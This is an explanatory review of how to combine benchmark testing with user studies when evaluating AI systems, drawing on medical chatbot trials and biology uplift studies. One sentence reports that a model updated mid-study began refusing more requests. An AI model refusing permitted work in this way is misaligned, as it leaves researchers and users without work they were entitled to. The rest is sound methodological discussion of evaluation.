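# Combining large-scale testing of AI systems with close observation of how people use them

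## Two ways of testing an AI system and what each misses

Evaluating an AI system means gathering evidence about how well it works, what harm it could do and whether it suits a given purpose. Developers evaluate a system before they release it, buyers before they adopt it, and regulators when they have to decide whether it is safe enough. Most evaluation methods belong to one of two traditions, automated testing and user studies, and a combined study uses both. In automated testing, which comes from computer science, a program sends the system a large number of inputs and scores the outputs, and no person takes part. In user studies, which come from psychology and human-computer interaction (the study of how people work with computers), researchers watch and question people who are using the system.

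Someone might tell a health-advice chatbot that their chest has hurt since the morning. A large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind most current chatbots, produces an answer. The person might then call an ambulance, take an antacid, ask another question or go to bed. An automated test can establish whether the answer was medically sound, but not what the person would do next, because no person takes part in the test. A researcher sitting beside the person would see what they did, but would observe only one person on one occasion.

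### Automated testing

The usual tool is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring them. For the health chatbot, it might contain several thousand patient questions. A program sends each question to the chatbot, stores the answer with the model version and settings, and scores the answer. A scripted run is a session like this, in which the system receives fixed or generated prompts and no person takes part. If a question has one right answer, the program checks whether the chatbot's answer matches it. Free-text advice has to be read to be scored, and at this scale the reader is often an LLM judge, a second language model that receives the answer and a written scoring sheet and returns a score or label.

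This kind of testing is cheap. In *MedHELM*, Bedi, Cui and colleagues (2025) ran nine models through 35 medical benchmarks, 22 with predefined answers and 13 requiring free text. They estimated the total cost at no more than $11,739 at May 2025 prices, or roughly $800 to $1,800 per model. Newer models have long since overtaken the ones they tested, so the cost is now of more interest than the ranking.

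*The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) attributes the popularity of benchmarks to metrics that are "standardized, scalable, and reproducible". For the health chatbot, that means every competing model gets the same questions, the thousandth question costs no more to run than the first, and another team can repeat the test after the next update. The paper also lists familiar problems with benchmarks. Fixed questions leave out the back-and-forth with a user. If a model saw the test questions during training, its score partly reflects memory. Once the leading models all score close to 100%, the benchmark no longer distinguishes between them.

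The judge is another weak point. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether LLM judges could detect incomplete answers to patients' questions, meaning answers that omit something a patient needs to act safely. Its main measure, AUC, is the probability that a judge scores a randomly chosen complete answer higher than a randomly chosen incomplete one, so 0.5 is chance. The judges' AUCs ranged from 0.49 to 0.66. Even when a judge and a clinician both called an answer incomplete, their reasons fully matched in only 24.6% of cases. For one answer, the clinician wanted a warning against weights that could drop on the abdomen, while the judge flagged missing contraindications such as pre-eclampsia, a complication of pregnancy.

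Bedi and colleagues got a better result with a jury of three models, which agreed with clinicians about as well as clinicians agreed with each other (intraclass correlations of 0.47 and 0.43, where 1 is perfect agreement). However, they checked only 56 answers, and the confidence interval for the jury runs from 0.10 to 0.69. The two findings do not contradict each other, because the tasks differed. The best judge that DeLucia and colleagues tried was GPT-5 Mini, a small model from August 2025, and a current model may well do better. Evaluators still have to check the judge against experts on the task at hand.

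### User studies

In a usability test, the researcher gives a participant a task, such as finding out whether a rash needs a doctor, and notes where the participant hesitates, misreads or gives up. Participants often think aloud. Researchers use interviews to learn what people expect and what they remember. For the project behind *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (2025), researchers wrote interview questions for community members about health chatbots, including when the responses might mislead. They also asked community members to point out good and bad signs in the answers to sample queries. In field observation, the researcher goes where people use the system, such as a waiting room or a kitchen table, and interferes as little as possible.

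*Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction* (2022) distinguishes people who interact with a model from people who only read and rate its outputs. A study that involves people is a user study only if they interact with the model. Doctors who grade chatbot answers are in the second group. Their grades improve the scoring of outputs but don't show what a worried parent does when using the chatbot.

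Free observation produces notes such as "she seemed rushed" or "he skipped the second paragraph". These notes are rich in detail, but two observers will write different ones. Structured observation records behaviour in categories defined in advance, so that researchers can count and compare cases. For the health chatbot, the categories might be "opens a second source before acting", "leaves out a symptom listed on the intake form" and "stops reading before the warning". Two people can then code the same trace (the record of one session, with its prompts, answers, actions and participant's notes) and work out how often they agree. However, behaviour outside the categories goes uncounted. For students of human-computer interaction, Mutlu's *Methodological Choices* reproduces a table by the management researchers Edmondson and McManus that pairs open-ended observation with new questions and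 systematically coded observation with mature ones. Someone who does not yet know how people misuse a health chatbot should therefore watch freely first and write the categories afterwards.

### Construct, ecological and external validity

Researchers in both traditions describe the weaknesses of a test in terms of validity, and three kinds matter here.

A construct is something an evaluation is meant to measure but cannot observe directly, such as over-reliance on a chatbot. **Construct validity** is how well a measure captures the construct. Counting how often people follow the chatbot's advice has poor construct validity as a measure of over-reliance, because following good advice is not over-reliance.

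**Ecological validity** is how closely a test's conditions resemble those of real use. *Rethinking Model Evaluation as Narrowing the Socio-Technical Gap* (Liao and Xiao, 2023) divides it, following the psychologist Mark Schmuckler, into context (whether the setting is like the real one), stimuli (whether the materials are what people would meet there) and response (whether the measure represents what people would actually do).

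**External validity** is whether a result holds for other people, places and times. A study can have ecological validity without external validity. For example, a study of real patients with real complaints in a single clinic is realistic, but its results may not hold at the clinic in the next town.

Microsoft's *Assessing AI system performance* describes an older case that shows why it is useful to keep stimuli and response separate. The PeopleLens, a pair of smart glasses, tells blind children who is around them. Its face-recognition component had earlier achieved over 90% accuracy, but the assembled system recognised only 10% of the people in a realistic dataset, where they did not always face the camera. Better test data exposed that failure without any users present. Use of the glasses showed that wearers could correct a missed face by looking up, but were confused when the glasses announced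 people who had already left. The developers concluded that they should concentrate on false identifications, which they could not have learned from accuracy figures.

### McGrath's trade-off

Researchers want results that generalise over people and situations, precise measurement and control of behaviour, and a realistic setting. The social psychologist Joseph McGrath spent much of his career on the difficulty of achieving all three in one study. *Validity and the Research Process* (Brinberg and McGrath, 1985) claims that a research strategy able to maximise any one of these aims virtually guarantees low levels of the other two.

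In a laboratory experiment on the health chatbot, every participant reads the same description of symptoms and gets the same prepared answer. The researcher can attribute differences in behaviour to whatever she varied, but the participants aren't ill, and they are whoever signed up. In a field study, she watches patients consult the chatbot about their own complaints. The stakes are real, but every case is different and she sees only one clinic. A survey of 5,000 representative adults covers the general population, but the respondents answer without having symptoms, and she controls almost nothing. A benchmark measures the system precisely, but it can't show how people behave because it doesn't involve any.

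McGrath regarded this as a law. He and Brinberg call the limits "inherent in the research process itself" rather than a result of scarce resources. In a 1995 essay, a page of which Mutlu reproduces, McGrath wrote that maximising all three is "not possible, in principle". Liao and Xiao, who apply his terms to language models, make the weaker claim that realism can conflict with control and with generality, but does not always. They focus mostly on a different trade-off, between realism and the time, resources and training a study requires.

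Both readings are partly right, because each fits a different side of the triangle. The trade-off between control and realism does look like a law. To compare how fifty people react to the same piece of bad advice, a researcher has to arrange for all fifty to receive it, and from then on the conversation no longer follows from what each of them wanted to know. A bigger grant pays for more participants but doesn't remove this constraint. The trade-off between generality and realism looks more like a matter of budget. With enough money, the clinic study can run in sixty clinics. A company with a large user base can go further and randomly vary the chatbot's answers among people who are using it for their own reasons. Even then, the company's logs end when the user closes the window, and finding out whether she took the tablets requires somebody to ask or watch her, which is intrusive.

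The argument is also about maximizing all three qualities at once. An evaluator usually needs only enough realism for the decision she has to make, rather than the most realistic study possible, and with more money she can often get enough of all three.

Brinberg and McGrath recommended studying the same problem with several different strategies, so that the studies do not all have the same flaws. They objected to furnishing a laboratory to look like real life. In their view this reduces precision somewhat without adding real realism, since participants still know that the situation serves the researcher's purposes. A sandbox is a controlled, instrumented environment in which people use a system under realistic conditions with limited risk. The objection is a serious one for sandboxes, and therefore for trials such as the pilot by the US standards institute NIST and the FRAME project that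 *Real-World AI Evaluation* (2026) presents. It is somewhat weaker for chatbots, because typing into a browser window is much the same in a sandbox as at home. But a sandbox still cannot reproduce the real need that leads someone to use a chatbot, such as having chest pain.

### Outputs and what follows from them

The current version of the problem comes from *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025), a position paper with co-authors from AI companies, universities and the UK's National Physical Laboratory. It sorts the effects of AI into three orders. First-order effects are the immediate outputs, such as an answer about chest pain, which may be accurate, biased or toxic. Second-order effects are what may follow from use, including changes in how people behave, as when a patient stops phoning the surgery because the chatbot is quicker. Third-order effects are broader changes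 in society, such as changes in how a health service allocates its staff once millions of patients do the same.

Schwartz and colleagues argue that benchmarks measure only first-order effects because of how they reach scale. Evaluators fix the dataset and constrain the task, usually to a single question and a single answer. Second-order effects arise from how people interpret an answer and act on it, which this procedure removes, so adding more benchmarks does not help. Schwartz and colleagues want evaluators to add red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make the system fail, and field testing, in which people use it for ordinary purposes. Their design for a field test applies structured observation on a large scale. Hundreds or even thousands of people use the system over several sessions in a sandbox, with randomisation and blinding, and annotators then mark up the dialogues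 to establish whether a given phenomenon occurred.

The argument is sound as far as it goes, but it isn't backed by an experiment of its own. Other researchers have begun to measure how far scripted scores diverge from results with real users. Schwartz and colleagues also define second-order effects loosely, as long-term outcomes. An evaluator can most easily observe what a person does in the ten minutes after reading an answer, which is more than an output but hardly long-term. A field test lasting some weeks can cover those ten minutes well and perhaps a change of habit. It will not show effects on the health service, and Schwartz and colleagues concede that even feedback from thousands of people does not automatically add up to insight about society.

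### The case for staying with automated tests

Many evaluators run only automated tests, partly because they are fast. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5 on June 30, 2026, and *Do AI chatbots find what experts would?* (2026) had begun testing it and two other consumer chatbots on medical questions by the second half of July. It used Cochrane reviews (systematic summaries of medical evidence) that appeared after the training data of all three chatbots ended, which also addresses the concern that they had memorised the answers. A field test needs a protocol for research on human subjects, recruitment and several sessions per person, so the developer may have replaced the model by the time the results are in.

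However, fast testing does not guarantee up-to-date results. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) compared the models in thousands of published evaluations with the best model available at the time of testing. The median paper was 10.45 points behind on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of model ability. That is about a third more than the distance from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5. Among papers that gave a testing date, the gap was 3.52 points. According to the paper, the most common type of evaluation in this literature is a simple test of a named model with no randomised trial, so slow human studies are unlikely to explain most of the lag.

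The other reason is sample size. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) tabulates studies of whether AI helps people with tasks relevant to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. One laboratory study had 8 participants. Another had 10, five with AI and five without, and the table marks it as underpowered, meaning too small to reliably detect a plausible effect. Others had 57 and 100.

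A small user study of the health chatbot also gives imprecise estimates. If 2 of 20 participants act on dangerous advice, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 1% to 32%. A scripted run that finds 500 dangerous answers to 5,000 independently sampled questions gives an interval of 9.2% to 10.8%. To show that a new warning label cuts the share of people who act on bad advice from 30% to 20%, a researcher would need about 290 people in each group (for 80% power at the usual 5% significance level).

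A small sample can be enough when the effect is large, as in the study with 57 novices, which found that AI multiplied their accuracy about fourfold. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) concludes from trial runs with volunteers that formal hypothesis testing makes no sense for studies of this kind, so they need not aim for statistical power. They should instead describe how AI changes what people do. This is persuasive when the purpose is to find out how things go wrong. If two people out of twenty stop reading before the warning, a developer has good reason to move the warning up. But a regulator who needs to know how many of a million users would do the same learns very little from those twenty. The narrow interval from the scripted run doesn't help either, because it covers only the AI's answers and users' behavior wasn't measured there.

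## Deciding whether automated tests are enough

Automated tests leave out the user, which matters only if people get different results with a system than the system gets alone. Two randomised trials have measured this difference, one with members of the public making medical decisions and the other with novices doing laboratory work.

### Medical decisions with a chatbot

Bean, Payne and colleagues ran the medical trial from Oxford and published it in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026 as *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios that people might face at home, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache. The three agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

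The researchers recruited 1,298 UK adults online, randomly assigned them to four arms and gave each person one or two scenarios. In three arms, participants consulted a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) as often as they liked. In the control arm, they used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or their own knowledge. Everyone chose a course of action and named the conditions they had considered, for a total of 600 responses per arm. The researchers also put the scenarios directly to the models, 60 times per model and scenario.

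| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model names one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant names one in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone picks the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant picks the right course of action | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

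People given a model were no better than the control group at choosing what to do, and they were worse at naming a relevant condition. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times higher (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13).

Participants left some information out of their conversations with the model. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely, and in 16 the opening message gave only part of what the model needed. In 7 of those 16, the participant mentioned more symptoms later. The models also made mistakes. Two people described a brain haemorrhage in very similar words. One was correctly advised to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

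More information was lost between the models' replies and the participants' final answers. Even when a model had mentioned a relevant condition, participants listed one only about half the time. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions participants listed, 38.7% were correct, so they did only slightly better than if they had picked at random from the models' suggestions.

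Bean and colleagues then checked whether automated tests would have predicted these results. They took 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark of medical exam questions. The models' scores on these questions were largely uncorrelated with participants' scores, and in several cases a model scored above 80% while its participants scored below 20%. They also replaced the participants with language models that played the patient. These simulated users named a relevant condition in 60.7% of conversations, far more often than real people did. Their scores on a scenario did not predict people's scores for naming conditions, and only weakly predicted people's scores for choosing a course of action. Simulated users also varied too little. In 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario, all ten got the course of action right or all ten got it wrong. This was one simple set-up,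 and better simulated users may match people more closely.

The trial found no significant gain from using the chatbots, but an evaluator who had only the scripted results would have expected one. The models chose the right course of action in 56.3% of runs, while participants across the trial did so 43.0% of the time, which suggested a possible gain of 13 percentage points.

However, the participants were paid £2.25 to describe symptoms they had read about rather than their own. Someone with real chest pain might describe it more fully, or might panic. Data collection ended in October 2024, so the trial also provides little direct evidence about current models. Bean and colleagues expected newer models to score higher on benchmarks but thought it unclear whether users would benefit.

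### Novices in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, studied work that depends on manual skill as well as understanding. They recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and leading AI models, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, participants worked without human guidance on five laboratory tasks relevant to biosecurity. The staff who assessed their work did not know who had used AI.

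The models included OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 series and Anthropic's Claude 4 series, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. They appeared highly capable on written tests. According to a post by the evaluation organisation METR (2026), o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties.

Four people in the AI arm (5.2%) and five in the internet arm (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, which was the main outcome. The risk ratio was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the 6.6% rate they saw without AI, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

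The secondary outcomes lean towards a modest benefit:

- The AI arm had higher success rates on four of the five tasks, but no difference was statistically significant. The largest hint was in cell culture, at 68.8% against 55.3% (P = 0.059).
- Among the 128 people who attended nearly all sessions, the cell-culture difference was significant (79.7% against 62.5%). This is weaker evidence, because people who stay to the end of a study are no longer a purely random selection.
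- More of the AI arm reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked.
- A statistical model that pooled the tasks, which the researchers added after seeing the data, put the effect on a typical task at 1.42 times the success rate, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

The trial makes a very large effect unlikely, though it doesn't show that AI was useless to novices. This surprised the experts and skilled forecasters who had made predictions. They had expected 12% of the internet arm and 27% of the AI arm to complete the core tasks. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, respondents' forecasts of biological risk moved closer together after they saw the result and each other's forecasts.

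Hong and colleagues suggest that novices could not recognise wrong answers or didn't know what to ask next. About 40% of the AI arm never uploaded an image, and both arms rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. But in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) analysed the transcripts and found that the models had often given incorrect advice. Models from 2026 gave better advice. Part of the gap therefore came from the models, and existing written tests had missed it. Scripted runs based on participants' actual questions might have caught it, but nobody had those questions before the trial.

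*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), the study with 57 novices mentioned earlier, used many of the same models but set biology problems that people could complete on a screen. Access to AI multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 4.16 (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), raising accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. Participants working on a screen can copy the model's text straight into their answers, whereas those in a laboratory have to act on it. This probably explains much of the gap between the two studies' results, though they differ in other ways too.

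### Cases where tests and use agree

People using a model sometimes do better than the model does alone. *ChatBench* (2025) compared people's accuracy on benchmark questions when they had an AI's help with the AI's own accuracy. With GPT-4o, people were less accurate than the model alone on 57% of questions and more accurate on 15%. With the much weaker Llama-3.1-8b, they were less accurate on 39% and more accurate on 44%. A poor score when a model is tested alone therefore does not prove that the model is useless to people.

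A model's ability can also carry over to its users. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a randomised trial of 68 students. Those with access to a language model chose the correct top diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without. Medical students may be better than the public at telling which suggestion fits the case, but that can't be the whole explanation, because in the pilot trial *Integrating Large Language Models Into Trauma Education for Medical Students*, access to a model did not make students' decisions faster or more accurate. Those students worked in teams on simulated emergencies, and members of teams with the model often stopped talking to each other to read its output.

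Other disagreements come from how the test presents its questions. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, on how urgently patients needed care. Their average accuracy was 63.6% with exam-style prompts and 70.1% with messages written the way a patient might write them. Making the test more realistic raised the score and required no human participants.

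*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) points out that most medical benchmarks use cases already written in clinical form, so they skip the stage at which a patient tries to explain what is wrong. The paper defines behaviours for that stage that an evaluator can check in the model's output, such as asking key questions before advising and correcting an unsafe plan. If participants in the Oxford trial left out symptoms, a scripted run can test whether a newer model asks for them, but not whether the participants would answer or take the advice.

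In the most recent large study, expert ratings and users' reports agreed on which chatbots were better. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) offered 5,960 users of the Google Health App one of three chatbots to help them prepare for a doctor's appointment. Clinicians rated conversations with the two purpose-built versions as more comprehensive and better fitted to the patient than those with a basic chatbot. Users of the purpose-built versions also more often reported feeling prepared. This gives some support to ranking versions by expert ratings, but the clinicians were rating conversations with real people, so the study doesn't show that a scripted run would have given the same ranking. Users who feel prepared just after a chat also may not ask the right question at the appointment.

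None of these studies repeats the Oxford trial with models from late 2026, so it is unclear how much of its gap remains.

### What a trial costs

The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant, and took a team of four more than a year, during which four new frontier models came out. METR compares this with the cost of developing two leading biology benchmarks, about $0.4 million and $2.9 million, and argues that a shortage of skilled staff is a bigger obstacle than money. But once a benchmark exists, running it on another model is cheap. *MedHELM* cost under $12,000 to run, whereas adding a model to a trial requires more people, or at least more of their time. METR responds that new models often beat a benchmark within months, after which it can no longer help to rule out a risk.

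Trials without a laboratory can be much cheaper and faster. Bean and colleagues collected their data in under eight weeks, and the fees for their 1,298 participants come to about £2,900. Publication took another sixteen months, but a company or regulator running a trial for its own decision doesn't have to wait for a journal. It should plan for the eight weeks plus time for preparation and analysis.

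Trials can also be large if they take place where people already use the service. The field experiment in *Directional AI Advice* (2026) randomly assigned patients to have access to a medical chatbot or not, and covered 179 physicians and more than 17,000 patient visits. Most outside evaluators can't arrange such a trial without the service operator's cooperation.

### Threats to validity and their remedies

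Studies with people can also produce wrong results. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners who had run or were running uplift studies, which compare people's performance with and without AI. The practitioners described nine problems. Some threaten construct or external validity, and others threaten internal validity, which is whether the AI caused the measured difference.

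| Problem | Validity at risk | Remedies that practitioners proposed |
|---|---|---|
| The tasks cover only some routes to the outcome | Construct | Shared task libraries, scores for sub-tasks |
| "Without AI" is hard to define when AI is built into ordinary software | Construct | Standard control conditions, a clear account of what the AI replaces |
| The people of interest are unavailable or too expensive | External | Using phased product launches as natural experiments |
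| Skill with AI varies and keeps growing | Internal, external | Measuring skill, training everyone, randomising within skill levels |
| The model changes during the study | Construct, internal | Access to fixed, numbered versions |
| Control participants use AI or learn from those who do | Internal | Blocked sites, separate groups, an amnesty for people who admit it |
| Participants expect AI to help | Internal, external | Assessors who don't know the arms, statistical checks afterwards |
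| Reports leave out methods for commercial or security reasons | External | Advisory boards, fuller reports for vetted readers |
| Readers apply the result to later models | External | Explicit baselines, version records, standard tasks |

Paskov and colleagues think the problem most specific to AI is that models change. One interviewee saw a model begin to refuse more requests after an update and lost access to the earlier version. GPT-5 became available about three-quarters of the way through the laboratory trial. Everyone in the AI arm got it at the same time, so the comparison between the arms stayed fair, but the result applies to a changing set of models rather than any single one.

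It is also hard to keep a control arm free of AI. Hong and colleagues blocked AI sites and the AI summaries in search results, but 4 of the 76 people in the internet arm still reported occasional AI use. Bean and colleagues let their control arm use anything. If they repeated the trial today with the same instruction, many people in that arm would read an AI summary at the top of their search results, and the trial would compare one AI product with another. That may be the right comparison for a health service deciding whether a chatbot adds anything, but it's the wrong one for estimating what AI as a whole has changed.

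The remedies are proposals, and the interviews don't show how well they work. Only one of the interviewees worked for an AI company. Some remedies are also subject to McGrath's trade-off, since separating participants and blocking websites make a study less realistic. Paskov and colleagues conclude that policy should be based on several studies with complementary designs. That is hard to dispute, but it is of limited help to someone who can afford only one study.

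### A rule for choosing

To choose a method, an evaluator can write down the decision to be made and trace the steps from the system's output to the outcome that matters for that decision. If no person acts in any of those steps, automated tests are enough. For example, *ChatGPT Is Still Not Good Enough at Giving Care-Seeking Advice* ran 45 patient descriptions ten times each through 16 ChatGPT models, for 7,200 assessments in all. It examined whether newer models gave more accurate advice and how much the advice varied between runs. Both questions are about the models' output, so a user study would have added only noise.

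If a person does act along the path, the next question is whether their behaviour could change the decision. Suppose scripted runs show that the health chatbot gives dangerous advice in 0.5% of conversations. If a million users have one conversation each, 5,000 of them would receive dangerous advice, and 500 would act on it if one in ten followed the advice they were given. A developer who would withdraw the chatbot at 500 can do so now, but one who would accept 500 and not 5,000 needs to find out how many users follow the advice.

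This calculation holds only if the 0.5% comes from messages like those real users send, since the Oxford trial showed how much worse models do when people leave things out. It covers only harm that begins with bad advice, and it can't show that a chatbot is beneficial, because people also fail to act on good advice.

Some questions need both kinds of evidence. If 300 participants each have one conversation with this chatbot, on average only 1.5 of them will receive dangerous advice, and there is a 22% chance that none will. A scripted run of 5,000 conversations would produce about 25 cases. Researchers can therefore use the automated arm (the part of a combined study that uses machines to reach a large scale) to find rare failures and estimate how often they occur. They can use the observation arm, in which they record what real people do with the system, to learn how people respond to those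 failures.

| Question about the health chatbot | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Does it give the same advice when the same message is repeated? | Automated tests |
| Does it ask about symptoms that the user has left out? | Automated tests, with messages modelled on real ones |
| Do people notice the warning at the end of an answer? | People, in a small observation study |
| Do people choose the right level of care more often than with a search engine? | People, with a randomised control arm |
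| How many users would act on a rare but dangerous answer? | Both |
| Is the chatbot still safe after its third update since the last trial? | Both, with automated tests at each update and people at intervals |

How certain an evaluator needs to be depends on the stakes. If the worst outcome is that users find a feature annoying, the evaluator can run automated tests, watch a few people use it, and correct mistakes after release. If people could die, a good benchmark score is not enough when a person has to interpret the system's answer, and a study with twenty participants is too small to show that serious errors are rare.

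Finally, the results have to arrive while they are still useful. If the supplier is likely to replace the model before a trial ends, the evaluator can run a shorter study or concentrate on findings that are likely to hold for later models, such as which symptoms people forget to mention. METR proposes continuing to run benchmarks on every new model and holding in-depth trials perhaps twice a year, partly to check whether the benchmarks are still predictive. That works if a developer can tighten safeguards after a bad result and the risk in the meantime is tolerable. A developer that publishes a model's weights for anyone to download can't take them back, so the trial has to come before the release.

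## Choosing how to join the two kinds of study

An evaluator who needs both automated tests and observation has to decide which comes first and how one will inform the other. John Creswell and Vicki Plano Clark distinguish three core designs for combining numbers with qualitative evidence in their widely used textbook, *Designing and Conducting Mixed Methods Research*. In an explanatory sequential design, researchers collect the numbers first, then observe or interview people to explain them. In an exploratory sequential design, they observe first and collect numbers afterwards. In a convergent design, they do both at the same time and compare the results. Earlier editions also describe an embedded design, which places a smaller study of one kind within a larger study of the other. All four work for AI systems, where the numbers may come from a scripted run, a company's logs or a trial.

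### A large test first, then observation

This order suits an evaluator with a result she can't explain. Penda Health, a chain of private clinics in Nairobi, had such a result. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of medical training and a one-year supervised internship. In February 2024, Penda introduced AI Consult, a language model that commented on visit notes when the clinician pressed a button. For *Safety of a large language model based clinical decision support*, physicians reviewed 1,469 records from July to September 2024. The model's advice on managing the patient agreed with local guidelines in 99% of the records, but clinicians left their notes unchanged in 62%.

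Some of those notes may have needed no change. For the rest, the records don't show whether the clinician disagreed with the advice, never read it, or received it after the patient had gone to the pharmacy, and each of these calls for a different remedy. *A Mixed-Methods Evaluation of Clinician Experiences and Adoption Patterns* therefore combines usage data from every consultation over eight months with qualitative data from 42 staff members. Clinicians had used an earlier version of the tool in only about 60% of visits. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) attribute this to the button clinicians had to press, which interrupted the visit. Penda made the next version run automatically.

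A large test can also help observers choose which situations to study. Suppose a health chatbot gives dangerous advice in 0.5% of conversations overall, but the test shows that the rate is 10% when the user mentions two medicines at once. Observers who give participants that situation will see three failures in 30 sessions on average. With randomly chosen situations, they would need 600 sessions to see as many.

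The observation phase can be small, so the main drawback of this design is delay. The evaluator can't recruit for the second study until she has analysed the first, and by then the developer may have replaced the model. If so, she should at least repeat the scripted run on the new version before inviting participants. The design can also miss a problem because the results of the first study determine what the observers look for. If every scripted message contains a full list of symptoms, the run won't reveal failures that occur when people leave symptoms out, and the observers won't look for them.

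### Observation first, then a count

When nobody knows yet what people do with a system, observation has to come first. The researcher watches a few people, defines a behavior she saw clearly enough for a program or a trained coder to identify it, and then counts how often it occurs in a much larger set of conversations. In the Oxford trial, the researchers noticed from 30 conversations that people often gave the chatbot incomplete information. An evaluator could follow this up by removing one symptom at a time from several thousand scripted messages and recording how often the model asks about it.

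Small groups easily miss rare behaviour. If 5% of users do something, the chance of seeing it at least once among 20 participants is 64%. If 1% do it, the chance is 18%. A researcher who wants a 95% chance of seeing the 5% behaviour needs 59 participants who resemble the wider group of users.

More goes wrong when researchers turn an observation into a definition. Suppose observers notice people asking the chatbot to confirm a diagnosis they have already settled on, and this happens in 2% of conversations. A classifier that catches 90% of these cases and wrongly flags 3% of the other conversations will give a figure of 4.7%, and about six in ten of the flagged conversations will be false alarms. With 100,000 conversations, the margin of error from sampling is only about 0.1 percentage points, so the wrong figure will look very precise. Researchers can correct the figure statistically if people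 have coded a random sample by hand. A classifier can't count behaviour that leaves no trace in the log, such as phoning a sister before deciding what to do.

This design needs few participants but a lot of time from skilled staff, who have to write the definitions, try them out and rewrite them when two coders disagree.

### Both at once on the same scenarios

An evaluator who wants to know how far scripted scores mislead can give the same scenarios to the system alone and to people using it, as the Oxford trial did. The FRAME project also runs its two arms in parallel. Because neither study has to wait for the other, the model is less likely to change between them. The evaluator can also report the difference between the two scores on each scenario as a finding.

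However, the evaluator must choose the scenarios and the scoring before learning anything from either arm. She also needs both teams at the same time. If the scores disagree, she will know on which scenarios, but she may not know why unless someone reads the conversations.

To find out whether scripted scores predict people's scores for one model, the evaluator compares them across scenarios, so the number of scenarios limits what the comparison can show. With ten scenarios, a correlation has to exceed about 0.63 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. Recruiting more people per scenario makes each scenario's scores more accurate but doesn't add data points to the correlation.

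### Emotional use of ChatGPT

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) used a looser version of the parallel design. OpenAI analysed conversations on its own platform and ran a randomised trial with the MIT Media Lab. The two studies shared no scenarios, but the researchers applied the same automated classifiers to conversations from both. They were particularly interested in Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people talk to ChatGPT aloud.

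For the platform study, OpenAI ran about 36 million classifications on more than 3 million conversations. Each classifier is an LLM judge that answers one question about a conversation. Five broad classifiers look for signs of loneliness, vulnerability, self-doubt, problematic use and dependence. Narrower classifiers, such as one that checks whether the chatbot used a pet name, run only if a related broad classifier gives a positive result. This avoids running 20 more checks on a request for a recipe. To protect users' privacy, nobody read the conversations.

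The researchers compared the heaviest users of voice mode with a random sample of its users. The heavy users triggered every classifier more often, and some classifiers more than twice as often. Even among roughly 6,000 heavy users who mostly spoke English, emotional conversations were concentrated in a small group. For most classifiers, the majority of these users triggered them rarely or never, while a few did so in over half of their conversations. OpenAI also surveyed 4,076 users. Among the about 400 who had enough English conversations to compare with their answers, those who considered ChatGPT a friend triggered the classifiers more often, which is some evidence that the classifiers detect something real.

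The researchers recruited 2,539 people for the trial, and 981 completed it. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or no set topic. Participants used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days and filled in questionnaires about loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use.

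The two studies agree about heavy use. In the trial, too, a small group used ChatGPT far more than required, and longer use went with more emotional conversations, less contact with other people and greater dependence. This finding is a correlation even in the randomised trial, because the researchers randomised the voice and the topic but participants chose how long to use ChatGPT. It is also modest, since time spent accounts for about 5% of the variation in how participants' social contact changed (r = −0.217). People who had less contact to begin with used ChatGPT slightly more, so at least some of the relationship may come from low contact leading to heavier use.

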